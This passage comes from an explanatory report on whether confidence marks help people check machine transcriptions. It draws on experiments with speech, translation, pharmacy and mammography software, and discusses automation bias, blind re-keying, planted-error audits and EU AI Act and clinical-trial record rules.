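The same paper describes an experiment in which 36 native German speakers corrected three transcripts made by Whisper. Before correction, between 5.5 and 6.3 percent of the words were wrong. Each person worked once without marks, once with marks on about 4 percent of the words, and once with marks on 13 to 21 percent. The recording played once while they edited.

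Checkers reduced the word error rate by an average of 47% without marks, 48% with moderate marking and 45% with frequent marking. The differences were far from significant (p = .77).

With moderate marking, the odds that someone corrected an error were 2.6 times as high if it was marked. With frequent marking, the ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer distinguishable from 1. Of the 16 people who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they had started ignoring them. The marks may not have caused the extra corrections in the moderate condition, because low-scoring errors may have been more obvious. Still, the overall result is about what one would expect from the dictation experiment, where people caught 92 percent of marked errors and 71 percent of unmarked ones. At those rates, marking 36 to 64 percent of errors would give an overall catch rate of 79 to 84 percent,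 compared with 81 percent on a plain screen.

The German participants couldn't replay the audio, so a mark could make them doubt a word without helping them find the right one. A pharmacy checker who sees a mark on "05" can look at the ink again, so the experiment probably understates how much marks could help with handwriting. The measurements of recall may carry over better, since they don't depend on the user. In Martuscelli and colleagues' factory test, the scores of correct and wrong handwritten values also overlapped heavily.

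### When every planted error carries a mark

Translators who correct machine translations can see the source text, much as a checker can see the handwriting. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of highlights with no highlights. The main experiment had 24 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. Each translator worked with one of the four displays, so each display had only three translators per language. They all corrected translations of the same 64 documents, all biomedical abstracts or social media posts.

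The first kind of highlight marked places that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, which gives an idea of how well highlights could work with very good error detection. The second came from a program trained on human annotations to find errors. The third is closest to a handwriting-recognition program's confidence score. The researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts switched off and highlighted the words whose probabilities varied the most.

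The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and missing negations, to see how carefully people were checking. Six more translators in each language later looked for errors in a sample of 148 passages. The last two columns of the table give the average number of major errors they found. Before anyone corrected the translations, there were 55 major errors in the Italian sample and 39 in the Dutch.

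| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| From earlier translators | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| From the trained program | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| From the model's own uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

The best evidence that highlights help comes from the planted errors. Highlights raised the share of these errors that translators corrected by 16 to 19 percentage points. Yet even when every planted error was highlighted, translators left 40 percent of them uncorrected.

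The paper's results for individual planted errors also allow a rough check on unmarked ones. The trained program highlighted six of the errors in both languages. Translators who saw its highlights corrected these 78 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for translators without highlights. The program missed three errors in both languages. Translators with its highlights corrected these 36 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those without. This drop is much smaller than in the dictation experiment, but it comes from only 18 attempts in each group. The correction rate fell from 100 to 50 percent for one of the three errors and rose for the other two.

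The major errors in the last two columns don't show a consistent benefit from highlighting. In Italian, translations made with highlights from the model's uncertainty had more than twice as many remaining errors as those made without highlights, but in Dutch they had fewer. Highlights from earlier translators did very well in Italian but worst of all in Dutch. With three translators in each group, one careless person could produce differences of this size. Sarti and colleagues also found no notable differences in most of the overall quality ratings.

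The 100 percent coverage in the bottom row is probably too optimistic for a machine that reads handwriting. The researchers planted the errors before they computed the highlights, so the model was scoring words it hadn't produced. It is likely to give such words a low probability. A real misreading is the word the machine itself ranked first, so its probability may well be high.

Most of the translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some found the highlights distracting, and some said they had stopped relying on them after noticing errors that weren't highlighted. Their correction rates for the planted errors suggest that the highlights helped the translators more than they realised.

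The results for planted errors such as swapped numbers are the most relevant to handwriting, because these errors resemble transcription errors. Translators without highlights corrected one pair of swapped numbers 17 percent of the time, compared with 33 to 67 percent for those with highlights. The overall quality ratings are less relevant, because a translator can also improve a sentence that is already correct, which isn't possible with a correctly transcribed dose.

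### Pharmacists with a second opinion

A pharmacist who checks a filled prescription compares the pills in the bottle with a picture of the right ones. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists did this on a screen. Each made 100 checks without help and 100 with advice from an image-recognition program. The program showed its advice as four checkboxes for features such as the pill's colour and shape. Four green boxes meant "accept", and anything else meant "reject" (*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*).

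The researchers randomly assigned half of the pharmacists to see a histogram as well. It showed 50 estimates of how likely the program's identification was to be right, so a wide spread indicated high uncertainty. The table gives the share of correct decisions. The values without advice are averages for all wrong bottles and all right bottles.

| Bottle and advice | Checks with advice per person | No advice | Advice only | Advice and histogram |
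|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, program advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, program advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, program advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, program advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Advice to reject a bottle works like a mark. It covered 22 of the 24 wrong bottles, so r was 0.92. Pharmacists who saw only the advice caught about 90.5 percent of all the wrong bottles, compared with 81.2 percent without advice. The marks passed the break-even test comfortably because they covered so many of the errors. But when the program wrongly advised rejecting the right pills, the share of correct decisions fell by about 13 points. The equivalent in checking handwriting would be a false alarm that leads someone to change a correct dose.

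Adding the histogram made pharmacists more cautious. They caught about 95 percent of the wrong bottles but also rejected 7.6 percent of the right ones, compared with 4.6 percent for those who saw only the advice. Overall, 93.1 percent of their decisions were correct, compared with 94.2 percent for the advice-only group. The extra caution may still be worthwhile, as Lester and colleagues argue, because giving a patient the wrong pills does far more harm than checking a bottle twice. They suggest that the histogram reminded pharmacists that the program could be wrong.

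They also conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from bad advice to accept the wrong pills. The evidence for this is very weak. Each person saw only two such bottles, so each group made 30 decisions. About 25 were correct with the histogram and 23 without it. We can't tell from this result whether showing uncertainty helps people catch errors that the machine has missed.

This experiment comes closest to checking a handwritten dose, because the pharmacist compares two things on the screen. But the program was checking bottles that a separate process had filled. A handwriting recognition program's confidence score comes from the same system that made the error, so it is likely to flag fewer errors than a separate checker would. A hospital could come closer to the pharmacists' setup by having a different model check the readings.

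The researchers also lowered the program's accuracy from 98.5 to 79 percent to get enough examples of bad advice. About a quarter of the bottles contained the wrong pills, compared with dispensing errors in 1.5 percent of real prescriptions. People checked different bottles with and without advice, so some of the improvement could come from easier images.

### Do marks save time?

Marks could still be worth using if they made checking faster without changing the share of errors people catch. In the dictation experiment, people took 9.7 seconds per paragraph with underlining and 9.0 seconds without it, a difference that wasn't significant. The German speech experiment couldn't measure time savings because everyone had to keep up with the recording.

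No kind of highlight made the professional translators consistently faster. Sarti and colleagues compared the translators' speed with highlights to their speed in a later task without them. With highlights, two thirds were slower on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, but two thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. The researchers suggest that highlights in the biomedical texts led people to look up technical terms, while those in the posts often marked problems of style that were quick to fix. Someone checking a clinical record may likewise have to look up a misread drug name, but may need only a glance at the ink to spot a missing decimal point.

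The pharmacists who saw the histogram took 4.8 to 7.6 seconds per check on average, depending on the type of case, and those who saw only the advice took 5.1 to 9.3 seconds. It seems odd that an extra chart would save time, and the groups differed in ways that could affect speed. Pharmacists in the histogram group were about seven years younger on average, and only one had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group.

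Checking faster may also mean catching fewer errors. In a separate experiment, Stedman had people check the Microsoft reader's output without confidence marks. Five people with a limit of three minutes per form took 159 seconds on average and caught 82 percent of the reader's errors. Six people with no limit, who knew the two best performers would get a bonus, took 229 seconds and caught 96 percent. The groups were small and the bonus may have helped, but the 14-point difference is much larger than the overall gain from marks in either speech experiment. A hospital that adds marks and then expects staff to check faster could easily end up with more errors.

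### Running the test on real forms

An organisation can measure r without asking anyone to use the marks, by taking a batch of fields with known correct text, finding the reader's errors, and counting how many score below the threshold. The table shows the overall catch rate for several readers, assuming people catch 92 percent of marked errors and 71 percent of unmarked ones, as they did in the dictation experiment. Without marks, people in that experiment caught 81 percent of errors.

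| Reader | Errors that carry a mark | Marks that are false alarms | Predicted catch rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's handwriting reader, marking only poor confidence | 83% | 59% | 88% | +7 |
| Nine speech recognisers | 36 to 64% | 45 to 59% | 79 to 84% | −2 to +3 |
| Sarawgi and colleagues' reader for Old Nepali | 25% | 64% | 76% | −5 |

The prediction in the top row is the least reliable because it assumes that checkers would pay as much attention to marks on almost half of the words as they did to marks on one word in eight. The experiment with frequent marks on German transcripts suggests that they wouldn't.

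To measure m, u and b, the hospital needs its own checkers to work on similar forms with and without marks. The forms should come in a random order, and each checker should have the same amount of time. The hospital should also record how often they change correct readings, and keep the results for doses separate from those for remarks.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 85 to 90 percent, such a trial needs about 680 errors with each display, assuming that people catch or miss each error independently. If the reader gets 5 percent of fields wrong, each display needs almost 14,000 fields. Measuring u precisely takes even more fields, because only some of the errors are unmarked. A small clinic probably can't collect that many, but it can still measure r. If the marks cover only a quarter of the wrong doses, the clinic has good reason to leave the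 marks off the screen and have someone check every dose against the ink.

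## Why are unmarked errors missed, and how can they be caught?

Leaving marks off the screen doesn't stop people from missing confident errors. In the dictation experiment, people missed 18 percent of them even on the plain screen. A checker may miss a wrong, unmarked "Lot 11" because yellow marks elsewhere on the page drew attention away from it, because the checker took the missing mark as a sign that the reading was right, or because the checker had seen so few errors that day that another seemed unlikely. Hiding the marks addresses only the first cause and part of the second.

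### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists call it automation complacency when people watch a machine less closely than its reliability warrants, and automation bias when they give its advice too much weight compared with other evidence, such as the handwriting itself. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on both, which researchers had usually studied separately, and proposed a single explanation based on attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the machine for their attention. A ward clerk who checks charts between phone calls is in that position.

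In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues say that wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. An unmarked misreading of a handwritten record involves both faults. If the machine reads "0.5" as "05" and shows it in plain black, the checker gets wrong advice and no warning.

### Cancers that the software failed to mark

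Some of the clearest evidence on trust in unmarked items comes from breast screening. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied radiologists and other specialists who used software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. An earlier British trial had found that the marks made no significant difference to the specialists' average accuracy. But the trial included too few cancers that the software missed to show what happened with those.

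The researchers therefore put together a set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong areas on 11, and left nine unmarked. Twenty specialists examined the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others later examined them without the marks. The table shows how often they correctly sent the patient for further tests.

| Cancers | With the software | Without it |
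|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked | 21% | 46% |

The differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. Experienced specialists later judged that six of the cancers, including four unmarked ones, were probably invisible on X-rays. Without those six, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33 and 54 percent. The percentages imply that specialists without the software had recalled those four cancers more than a third of the time, compared with 12 percent for unmarked healthy cases. The four may therefore have been visible, so leaving them out could understate the harm.

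An X-ray with no marks has nothing on it to draw the eye away from a cancer, so the low figure for unmarked cancers suggests that the specialists took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer. They had some reason to, because in each set of 60 cases from the earlier trial, at most two of the unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were, and several specialists didn't notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful. If an update made a hospital's handwriting reader worse, the checkers might not notice either.

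Relying on missing marks also had a benefit, because specialists with the software sent 6 percent of healthy women with unmarked X-rays for further tests, compared with 12 percent without it.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some specialists stopped searching early when they saw no marks, while others noticed something odd but decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The second possibility is worrying for handwriting, because showing the original beside the transcription wouldn't prevent it. A checker could look at a 7, notice its short top stroke, and still accept the machine's "1" because that "1" is unmarked.

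The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, but the group with the software had twice as many radiologists as the other, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain its lower results. Half of the cases were cancers, far more than in practice, and deciding whether a shadow is a cancer takes much more judgement than comparing a digit with the ink. We therefore shouldn't expect losses of the same size in a pharmacy.

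### When errors are rare

People also miss things because those things are rare. According to Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, people searching a display can miss 30 to 40 percent of targets when they appear on only 1 to 2 percent of trials. They may give up too soon, demand more evidence before reporting a target, or give the usual "nothing there" response by mistake. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) notes that false alarms usually fall along with correct detections, which suggests that people do demand more evidence. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports very poor detection of the rarest items in millions of trials from a phone game about screening airport baggage.

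Confidence marks make errors rarer in the unmarked text. In the invented batch from the beginning, 5 percent of all fields are wrong, but only 2.2 percent of the unmarked ones (20 out of 900). A more accurate machine might leave only four unmarked errors, but the checker would probably find a smaller share of them. The effect could be weaker than in the search experiments, because a checker compares fields one by one instead of looking for a single object in a cluttered picture.

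Changing checkers' instructions may help. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick out the item most like a target on every trial, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each. A registry could likewise require checkers to name the field on each page where the text matches the ink least well. It would need to test this on its own pages, since the experiments didn't involve transcription.

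### Typing the dose without seeing the machine's reading

Blind re-keying deals with all three causes. The person sees neither the machine's marks nor its reading, and has to type every selected field whether or not the machine misread it. The software then compares the two versions and sends any difference to another person. The best support comes from Barchard and colleagues' experiment, in which retyping was much more accurate than comparing by eye, although the entries being checked had been typed by people rather than read by a machine.

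Re-keying misses an error when the typist makes the same mistake as the machine. Suppose the machine gets 5 percent of doses wrong and the typist gets 0.29 percent wrong, the rate for single entry in Garza and colleagues' pooled studies. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 1.5 doses in 10,000. But people and machines can both misread faint decimal points. If one in 50 of the machine's errors comes from ink that the typist misreads in the same way, these errors alone will let ten wrong doses in 10,000 through.

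At that rate, re-keying 1,000 doses leaves one error. If typing a dose costs 0.20, twice as much as a careful check, and a wrong dose costs 500, the total is 700, compared with 2,600 for the careful checks in the earlier example. For remarks, where an error costs 2, re-keying would cost 202 and careful checks 110. A pharmacy could therefore re-key doses and leave remarks to an ordinary check. The typing box shouldn't suggest completions from the machine's reading, because the typist needs to work without seeing it.

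### A second reader, human or machine

A second machine can expose some confident errors by disagreeing with the first. How many it exposes depends on how much the two have in common, including the steps before recognition. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) tested a phone application on 49 photographs of 15 synthetic prescriptions. Six were typed, and Jayaraman wrote the other nine by hand, so the results cover only one person's handwriting.

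The application's first version cropped each line of writing with an upright rectangle. When a line sloped, the rectangle was mostly empty, and the recognition program could read it as blank. The handwritten photographs contained 45 medicine entries, counting each photograph separately. Two language models received the recognised text, and neither found any of the 45. Comparing the models would have revealed very little, because both depended on the same faulty cropping. A second reader should start from the original image and find the lines of writing independently.

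Jayaraman later repaired the cropping and added a vision-language model. When this model extracted medicines from the first program's text, it found 24 of the 45 entries and proposed five wrong names, most of them garbled versions of the right drug. When it reread the relevant lines from the image before extracting the medicines, it found 41 and proposed no wrong names. Both counts leave out the application's test for rejecting doubtful photographs. The software replaced the first reading with the second without comparing them, so these results don't measure how well disagreement between readings finds errors. Rereading took 42.5 of the 61 seconds spent on each photograph.

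A second checker can also make the same mistakes as the first. In the breast-screening experiment, all 20 specialists with the software missed the same two cancers. Of the 19 specialists without it, six recalled one and four recalled the other. Both cancers were among those that were probably invisible, so luck may partly explain the difference. A second checker should not see the marks or the first checker's corrections.

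If two checkers each catch 71 percent of unmarked errors and miss them independently, 8 percent of the errors remain. If half of the errors that one checker misses are ones that no checker would notice, about 17 percent remain. A second checker roughly doubles the labour cost, so it makes sense to limit the second check to fields where an error does serious harm.

### Sampling the unmarked fields

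Random checks show an organisation how many errors are getting through. After the normal checking is finished, the software draws unmarked fields at random and has someone type them from the image without seeing the stored text. The estimate is

errors remaining = N × (errors in the sample / n) / d

where N is the number of unmarked fields, n is the number sampled, and d is the share of errors that the sampling check itself finds.

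Suppose a registry samples 500 of the 20,000 unmarked fields it processed in a month and finds four errors. If the check catches every error in the sample (d = 1), the estimate for the month is 160 errors, or 0.8 percent of unmarked fields. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 40 to 410 errors, because the sample contained only four. If the check catches nine out of ten errors (d = 0.9), the estimate rises to 178.

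A registry will usually want to sample parcel numbers more heavily than other fields, and then it has to estimate the errors in each group separately. Suppose the 20,000 fields include 2,000 parcel numbers. The registry samples 300 of these and finds three errors, and samples 200 of the other fields and finds one. The estimates are 20 wrong parcel numbers and 90 other errors, for a total of 110. Pooling the samples would give 160, because parcel numbers had a higher error rate and made up most of the sample.

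The registry corrects only four errors by retyping 500 fields, so sampling can't replace checking, but it does show where to look next. If three of the errors come from one clerk's 7s, someone should check the rest of that clerk's entries. The registry can also sample before the normal check to measure how many unmarked errors the machine makes. The sampled fields should then look the same on screen as the doubtful ones, so the checker can't tell which readings had high scores.

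### Dose ranges, drug lists and registers

An automatic check compares a reading with information from outside the image. A pharmacy's software could flag warfarin at 25 mg a day because the dose is far above the usual range, even if the reading has a confidence score of 0.99. A hospital could flag a discharge date that falls before the admission date, and a land registry could flag a sale of lot 11 by someone who never owned it. These checks take no staff time until a reading fails one. But they can miss plausible errors, such as a warfarin dose read as 5 mg when the doctor wrote 2.5 mg, or another drug's name read as "prednisone", which is on every drug list.

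Jayaraman's application used several such rules to remove words known not to be drugs, such as clinic names, and any drug name that didn't share a line in the recognised text with a dose or a form such as "tablet". Without any rules, the first version produced 45 medicine names that weren't on the prescriptions. With all the rules, it produced one, and the rules removed no correct medicine.

The rules don't account for all of this result, however. The version without rules also lacked the test that rejects doubtful photographs, and the first version found only six of 76 medicine entries, so the rules had few correct names to remove. After Jayaraman improved the recognition, a rule requiring an exact match rejected the language model's correct spelling, "Nitrofurantoin", because the recognised text had "Nitrofurantonin". Allowing small differences let the correct name through, but also a garbled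 one. The application had no list of real drugs to check names against.

The numeric check caused more trouble, introducing seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named medicines across three versions of the application. It replaced the model's frequency and duration with numbers it found within 50 characters of the drug's name, which could reach the next prescription line. Atorvastatin once a day became twice a day because the metformin below it was taken twice a day. In the later application, restricting the check to each drug's own line cut the dosing errors from 12 to three among 51 medicines. One of the remaining three occurred because the recognised text placed two drugs' dosing lines after the second drug.

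Jayaraman designed several of these fixes after seeing the same photographs used to test them, so they may work less well on other prescriptions. The numeric check also shows why an automatic check should question a value rather than replace it. If the software had displayed "Does this say once or twice a day?" beside the ink, a person could have rejected the wrong number. Every rule still raises some false alarms, for example when a specialist prescribes an unusually high dose on purpose or a register contains an old mistake of its own.

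### Planting errors to measure the checker

An organisation can also estimate how many errors a checker misses by planting known ones. Stedman tested this in the experiment on time limits mentioned earlier. Twelve participants each checked 20 order forms that other people had filled in, though a program fault spoiled one participant's results. The participants didn't know that the software had replaced ten of the reader's results on each form with false ones.

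Stedman took the planted errors from the reader's list of alternative readings. If the reader is already wrong, an alternative may be the right text. In an earlier set of forms, the right reading was second, third or fourth on the list for 27 percent of the reader's errors, and lower down for another 8 percent. Stedman therefore skipped the first four places.

The table shows the correlation between the shares of planted and real errors that people caught.

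| Measured over | People with a time limit | People without one | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One form | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Four forms in a row | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| All 20 forms | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

Over a whole session, planted errors gave a good idea of who was checking well. The high correlations across all participants depend mainly on the people with a time limit, whose results varied a great deal. Those without a limit all did well, so their results differed little. For estimating errors, the gap between the catch rates for planted and real errors is more useful than the correlation. By Stedman's figures, that gap was about three percentage points on average and six at most.

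Time pressure affected people unevenly, which the averages given earlier (82 percent of real errors caught with the three-minute limit and 96 percent without it) don't show. Catch rates ranged from 61 to 95 percent among the five people with a limit, but only from 94.5 to 97 percent among the six without one. The best and worst checkers with a limit averaged 143 and 137 seconds per form, so a manager couldn't have told them apart by speed alone.

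A checker's catch rate on planted errors gives an estimate of the real errors that remain:

errors remaining = real errors corrected × (1 − c) / c

Suppose the software plants 100 errors among 2,000 fields. The checker corrects 84 of them, so c is 0.84, and also corrects 126 of the reader's own errors. The estimated number of errors remaining is 126 × 0.16 / 0.84 = 24, a residual error rate of 1.2 percent. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be from 75 to 91 percent, which gives between 12 and 42 remaining errors. On a screen with confidence marks, the software should plant some errors in unmarked fields and calculate a separate rate for them, because people are likely to miss more errors there.

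The estimate is less reliable for very good checkers. Stedman's participants without a time limit missed 6.7 percent of the planted errors but only 3.8 percent of the real ones, so the formula would have overestimated the remaining errors by nearly a factor of two. Ten planted errors per form is also a lot when the reader probably made about 12 of its own on a typical form. Planting fewer would save work but make the estimate less precise. Stedman suggests planting more when someone's catch rate drops and fewer when it is high. Frequent planted errors might also keep people alert by making errors less rare, but the experiment didn't test this.

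### Keeping planted errors out of real records

The 11 people left about 250 of the 2,200 planted errors uncorrected. In real records, an uncorrected planted error could be a false dose that the hospital had deliberately put on the screen, or a false hearing date in a court file.

The software should therefore never save a planted reading in the record. It can store the machine's original reading and change only what the checker sees. When the checker finishes a page, the software should remove any remaining planted errors and show the original readings beside the handwriting for a new check, because nobody has yet compared the two. Stedman recommends pointing out every planted error the checker missed before they accept the page, partly because a planted reading is occasionally correct.

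The page also has to stay out of the live system until the software has accounted for every planted error. Otherwise, a nurse might open the chart while the checker is still working on it, or a program crash could leave a false dose in it.

It would be safer to plant errors only in copies of old pages whose correct text is already known, and to mix these copies with the day's work. A false reading then never appears in a current patient's chart or an open case, even on the checker's screen. Checkers do spend time on pages that don't need checking, and the copies have to look like the current forms so that checkers can't recognise them. If someone's catch rate on the copies drops sharply, the hospital can send that day's real pages to a second person before anyone uses them.

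## What do the rules require, and how should unresolved doubt be recorded?

None of the rules discussed here requires software to show a checker its confidence scores. They are much more detailed about the record itself, such as whether an inspector can see what a value was before someone changed it. They contain little about illegible handwriting, so an organisation mostly has to decide for itself how to store a reading that is still in doubt after checking.

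### When is a handwriting reader high-risk in the EU?

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law covers and that an outside body must assess, as with many medical devices. Or its intended purpose can be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice.

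The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets both routes. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Land registration isn't on the list, so a reader that only indexes deeds is probably not high-risk. A reader that only transcribes court papers also seems not to be high-risk. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* places speech software that transcribes hearings outside the high-risk class, even though the transcripts join the case file and mistakes in them may affect someone's rights. The classification could change if an AI system then summarised the transcripts or selected the key arguments for the judge. None of the examples covers handwritten court papers, but there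 seems to be little reason to treat them differently from speech.

A reader that processes claims for public benefits is more likely to be high-risk, because deciding who is eligible for essential benefits is an Annex III use. The draft treats connected AI systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If the reader misreads a handwritten income of 900 as 9,000 and a second program uses that number to recommend refusing the claim, the two count as one high-risk system.

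Hospitals mostly have to consider the medical device route. A program that transcribes old charts for storage is probably not a medical device. But suppose a reader is part of a device that calculates a patient's next warfarin dose from handwritten charts, and the device needs an outside assessment. The European Commission's draft counts a component as a safety component if its failure, including wrong output, could endanger health, even if the vendor only meant it to save time. For example, software that makes a gas boiler more efficient is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide. The warfarin reader seems to meet the same test because it could misread 2.5 mg as 25 mg.

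### The exception for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system with an Annex III purpose can avoid being classed as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment that someone else makes, improves finished human work, or detects unusual patterns in past decisions. These exceptions don't cover the warfarin device because they apply only to Annex III systems.

One of the draft's examples is close to a handwriting reader. Software that scans visa files, converts them to text for indexing and sorts them into fixed folders could qualify for the exception. The software would lose the exception if it hid documents, labelled some as less useful than others, or assessed whether the applicant was credible. Software that profiles people can't use the exception at all.

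According to the draft, software that attributes "a score or ranking to input data" is unlikely to be performing a narrow task. Read literally, this could cover software that gives its reading of a date of birth a confidence score of 0.62. But the surrounding text is about judging how useful the material is for the decision, and a confidence score rates the software's own reading. A vendor would therefore have good grounds to argue that the score doesn't affect the exception. That argument would be weaker if the software used low scores to push badly written applications to the back of the queue, because people with poor handwriting would then wait longer.

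Adding a human checker doesn't by itself lower a system's risk class. According to the draft, human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and people must oversee high-risk systems in any case. The checker is relevant only as evidence that the software's task is narrow or preparatory.

General-purpose models can also fall under the high-risk rules. If a vendor presents a vision-language model as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. An organisation that uses a model for a high-risk purpose it wasn't sold for can take on the vendor's duties.

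The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Those products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. On 24 November 2026, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still gave 2 December 2027 as the start of a related duty for some users of Annex III systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

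### Interpretable output and automation bias

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy and the measures used to test it. A confidence score can help a checker interpret a reading, but the article doesn't prescribe a method. If a vendor displays "62%", Article 13 should oblige it to explain the number, including whether it is calibrated.

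Article 14, on human oversight, requires the vendor to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, though a vendor might argue that a warning in the training course is enough. The vendor also controls only some of the causes. The hospital, for example, decides how long checkers get for each form, which made a large difference in Stedman's small experiment on time limits. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, similarly concludes that the law's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context.

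### A draft rule on confidence scores in medicine factories

The closest thing to a rule on confidence scores is a draft for medicine manufacturers, *Annex 22*, from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. It covers AI in critical uses that directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity. When a company tests a model that classifies or predicts, the system should log the confidence score of each result where applicable. The model should also have a suitable threshold, and the company should consider having it output "undecided" when the score is very low. The draft does not require the system to show the operator the score.

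The company in Martuscelli and colleagues' test makes gene therapies, so its handwriting-recognition software could well come under this annex. Two other requirements would then be harder to meet than the one on scores. The software has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company must know how many errors its staff made with pen and calculator. If the company tests the software less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, it has to monitor the operator's performance as it would for any manual job. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every reading.

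The draft also bars large language models from critical uses, along with any model that can give different outputs for the same input. That would seem to rule out confidence scores based on agreement between several random runs. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering the ban on language models, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, thinks the ban may not survive, but considers calibrated thresholds a poor fit for language models because the models' probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true. This objection is weaker for transcription, because a developer can calibrate the scores against checked fields, as Kumar did with receipts.

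### What clinical trials require of transcribed data

Under ICH E6(R3), the current international guideline for clinical trials, the need to verify data that staff transcribe from paper into a computer system should depend on how critical the data are. The same reasoning led to checking every dose and letting some remarks through unchecked. The guideline sets no confidence threshold and has no separate rule for handwriting recognition.

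It does require computer systems to document the first entry and any later change or deletion, with the reason where appropriate. The US rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, are similar. They apply to records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, which include many trial records but not ordinary hospital charts. A system must keep a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of every operator action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier information.

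Suppose the machine reads a trial dose as "25 mg", and the checker corrects it to "2.5 mg" before saving. The audit trail may not have to include "25 mg", because Part 11 refers to entries and actions by operators, and a vendor could argue that a suggestion on the screen was never a record. If the software saves its readings before the checker corrects them, the correction is plainly a change to a record. Two products with the same screen could therefore produce different audit trails.

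A sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) would do well to keep the machine's reading either way, with its score and the software version. Without these records, nobody can later work out how many errors the machine made, how many the checkers caught, or whether the scores were calibrated.

Part 11 also requires systems to be able to produce accurate and complete copies for inspectors. Under ICH E6(R3), a certified copy must have the same information as the original, verified by a dated signature or a validated process. A good scan can meet that standard, but a transcription hardly can, because it leaves out the shape of the writing, which someone would need to see to question a reading. If a clinic keeps only the transcription, it can't settle a dispute about a decimal point.

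### Certified copies and illegible deeds

US federal courts similarly prefer the original. Under Rule 1005 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can prove what an official record contains with a certified copy, or with a copy that a witness has compared with the original and found correct. A party that cannot obtain such a copy with reasonable diligence can use other evidence. A machine transcription that nobody has compared with the deed would not qualify as either kind of copy.

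Section 27361.7 of California's Government Code covers land documents that a person can read but that are too faint to photograph well. The county recorder can ask for a legible original, or for a handwritten or typed copy that the person who made it certifies as true under penalty of perjury. The copy is attached to the faint document and becomes part of the record, so anyone who doubts a detail in the copy, such as a lot number, can check it against the faint document.

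That rule assumes somebody can read the text. Neither rule provides a notation for a word that nobody can read or that two careful people read differently.

### Illegible is not the same as empty

A database needs at least a few categories for recording why a field has no ordinary value. The ones below would cover most handwritten forms.

| On the page | What to store | What the next person should do |
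|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Empty | Treat the question as unanswered |
| Writing that nobody can read | Illegible | Ask the writer or find another document |
| Writing with two plausible readings | Both readings | Compare them with the image |
| Unknown, because the scan is cut off | Not captured | Go back to the paper |

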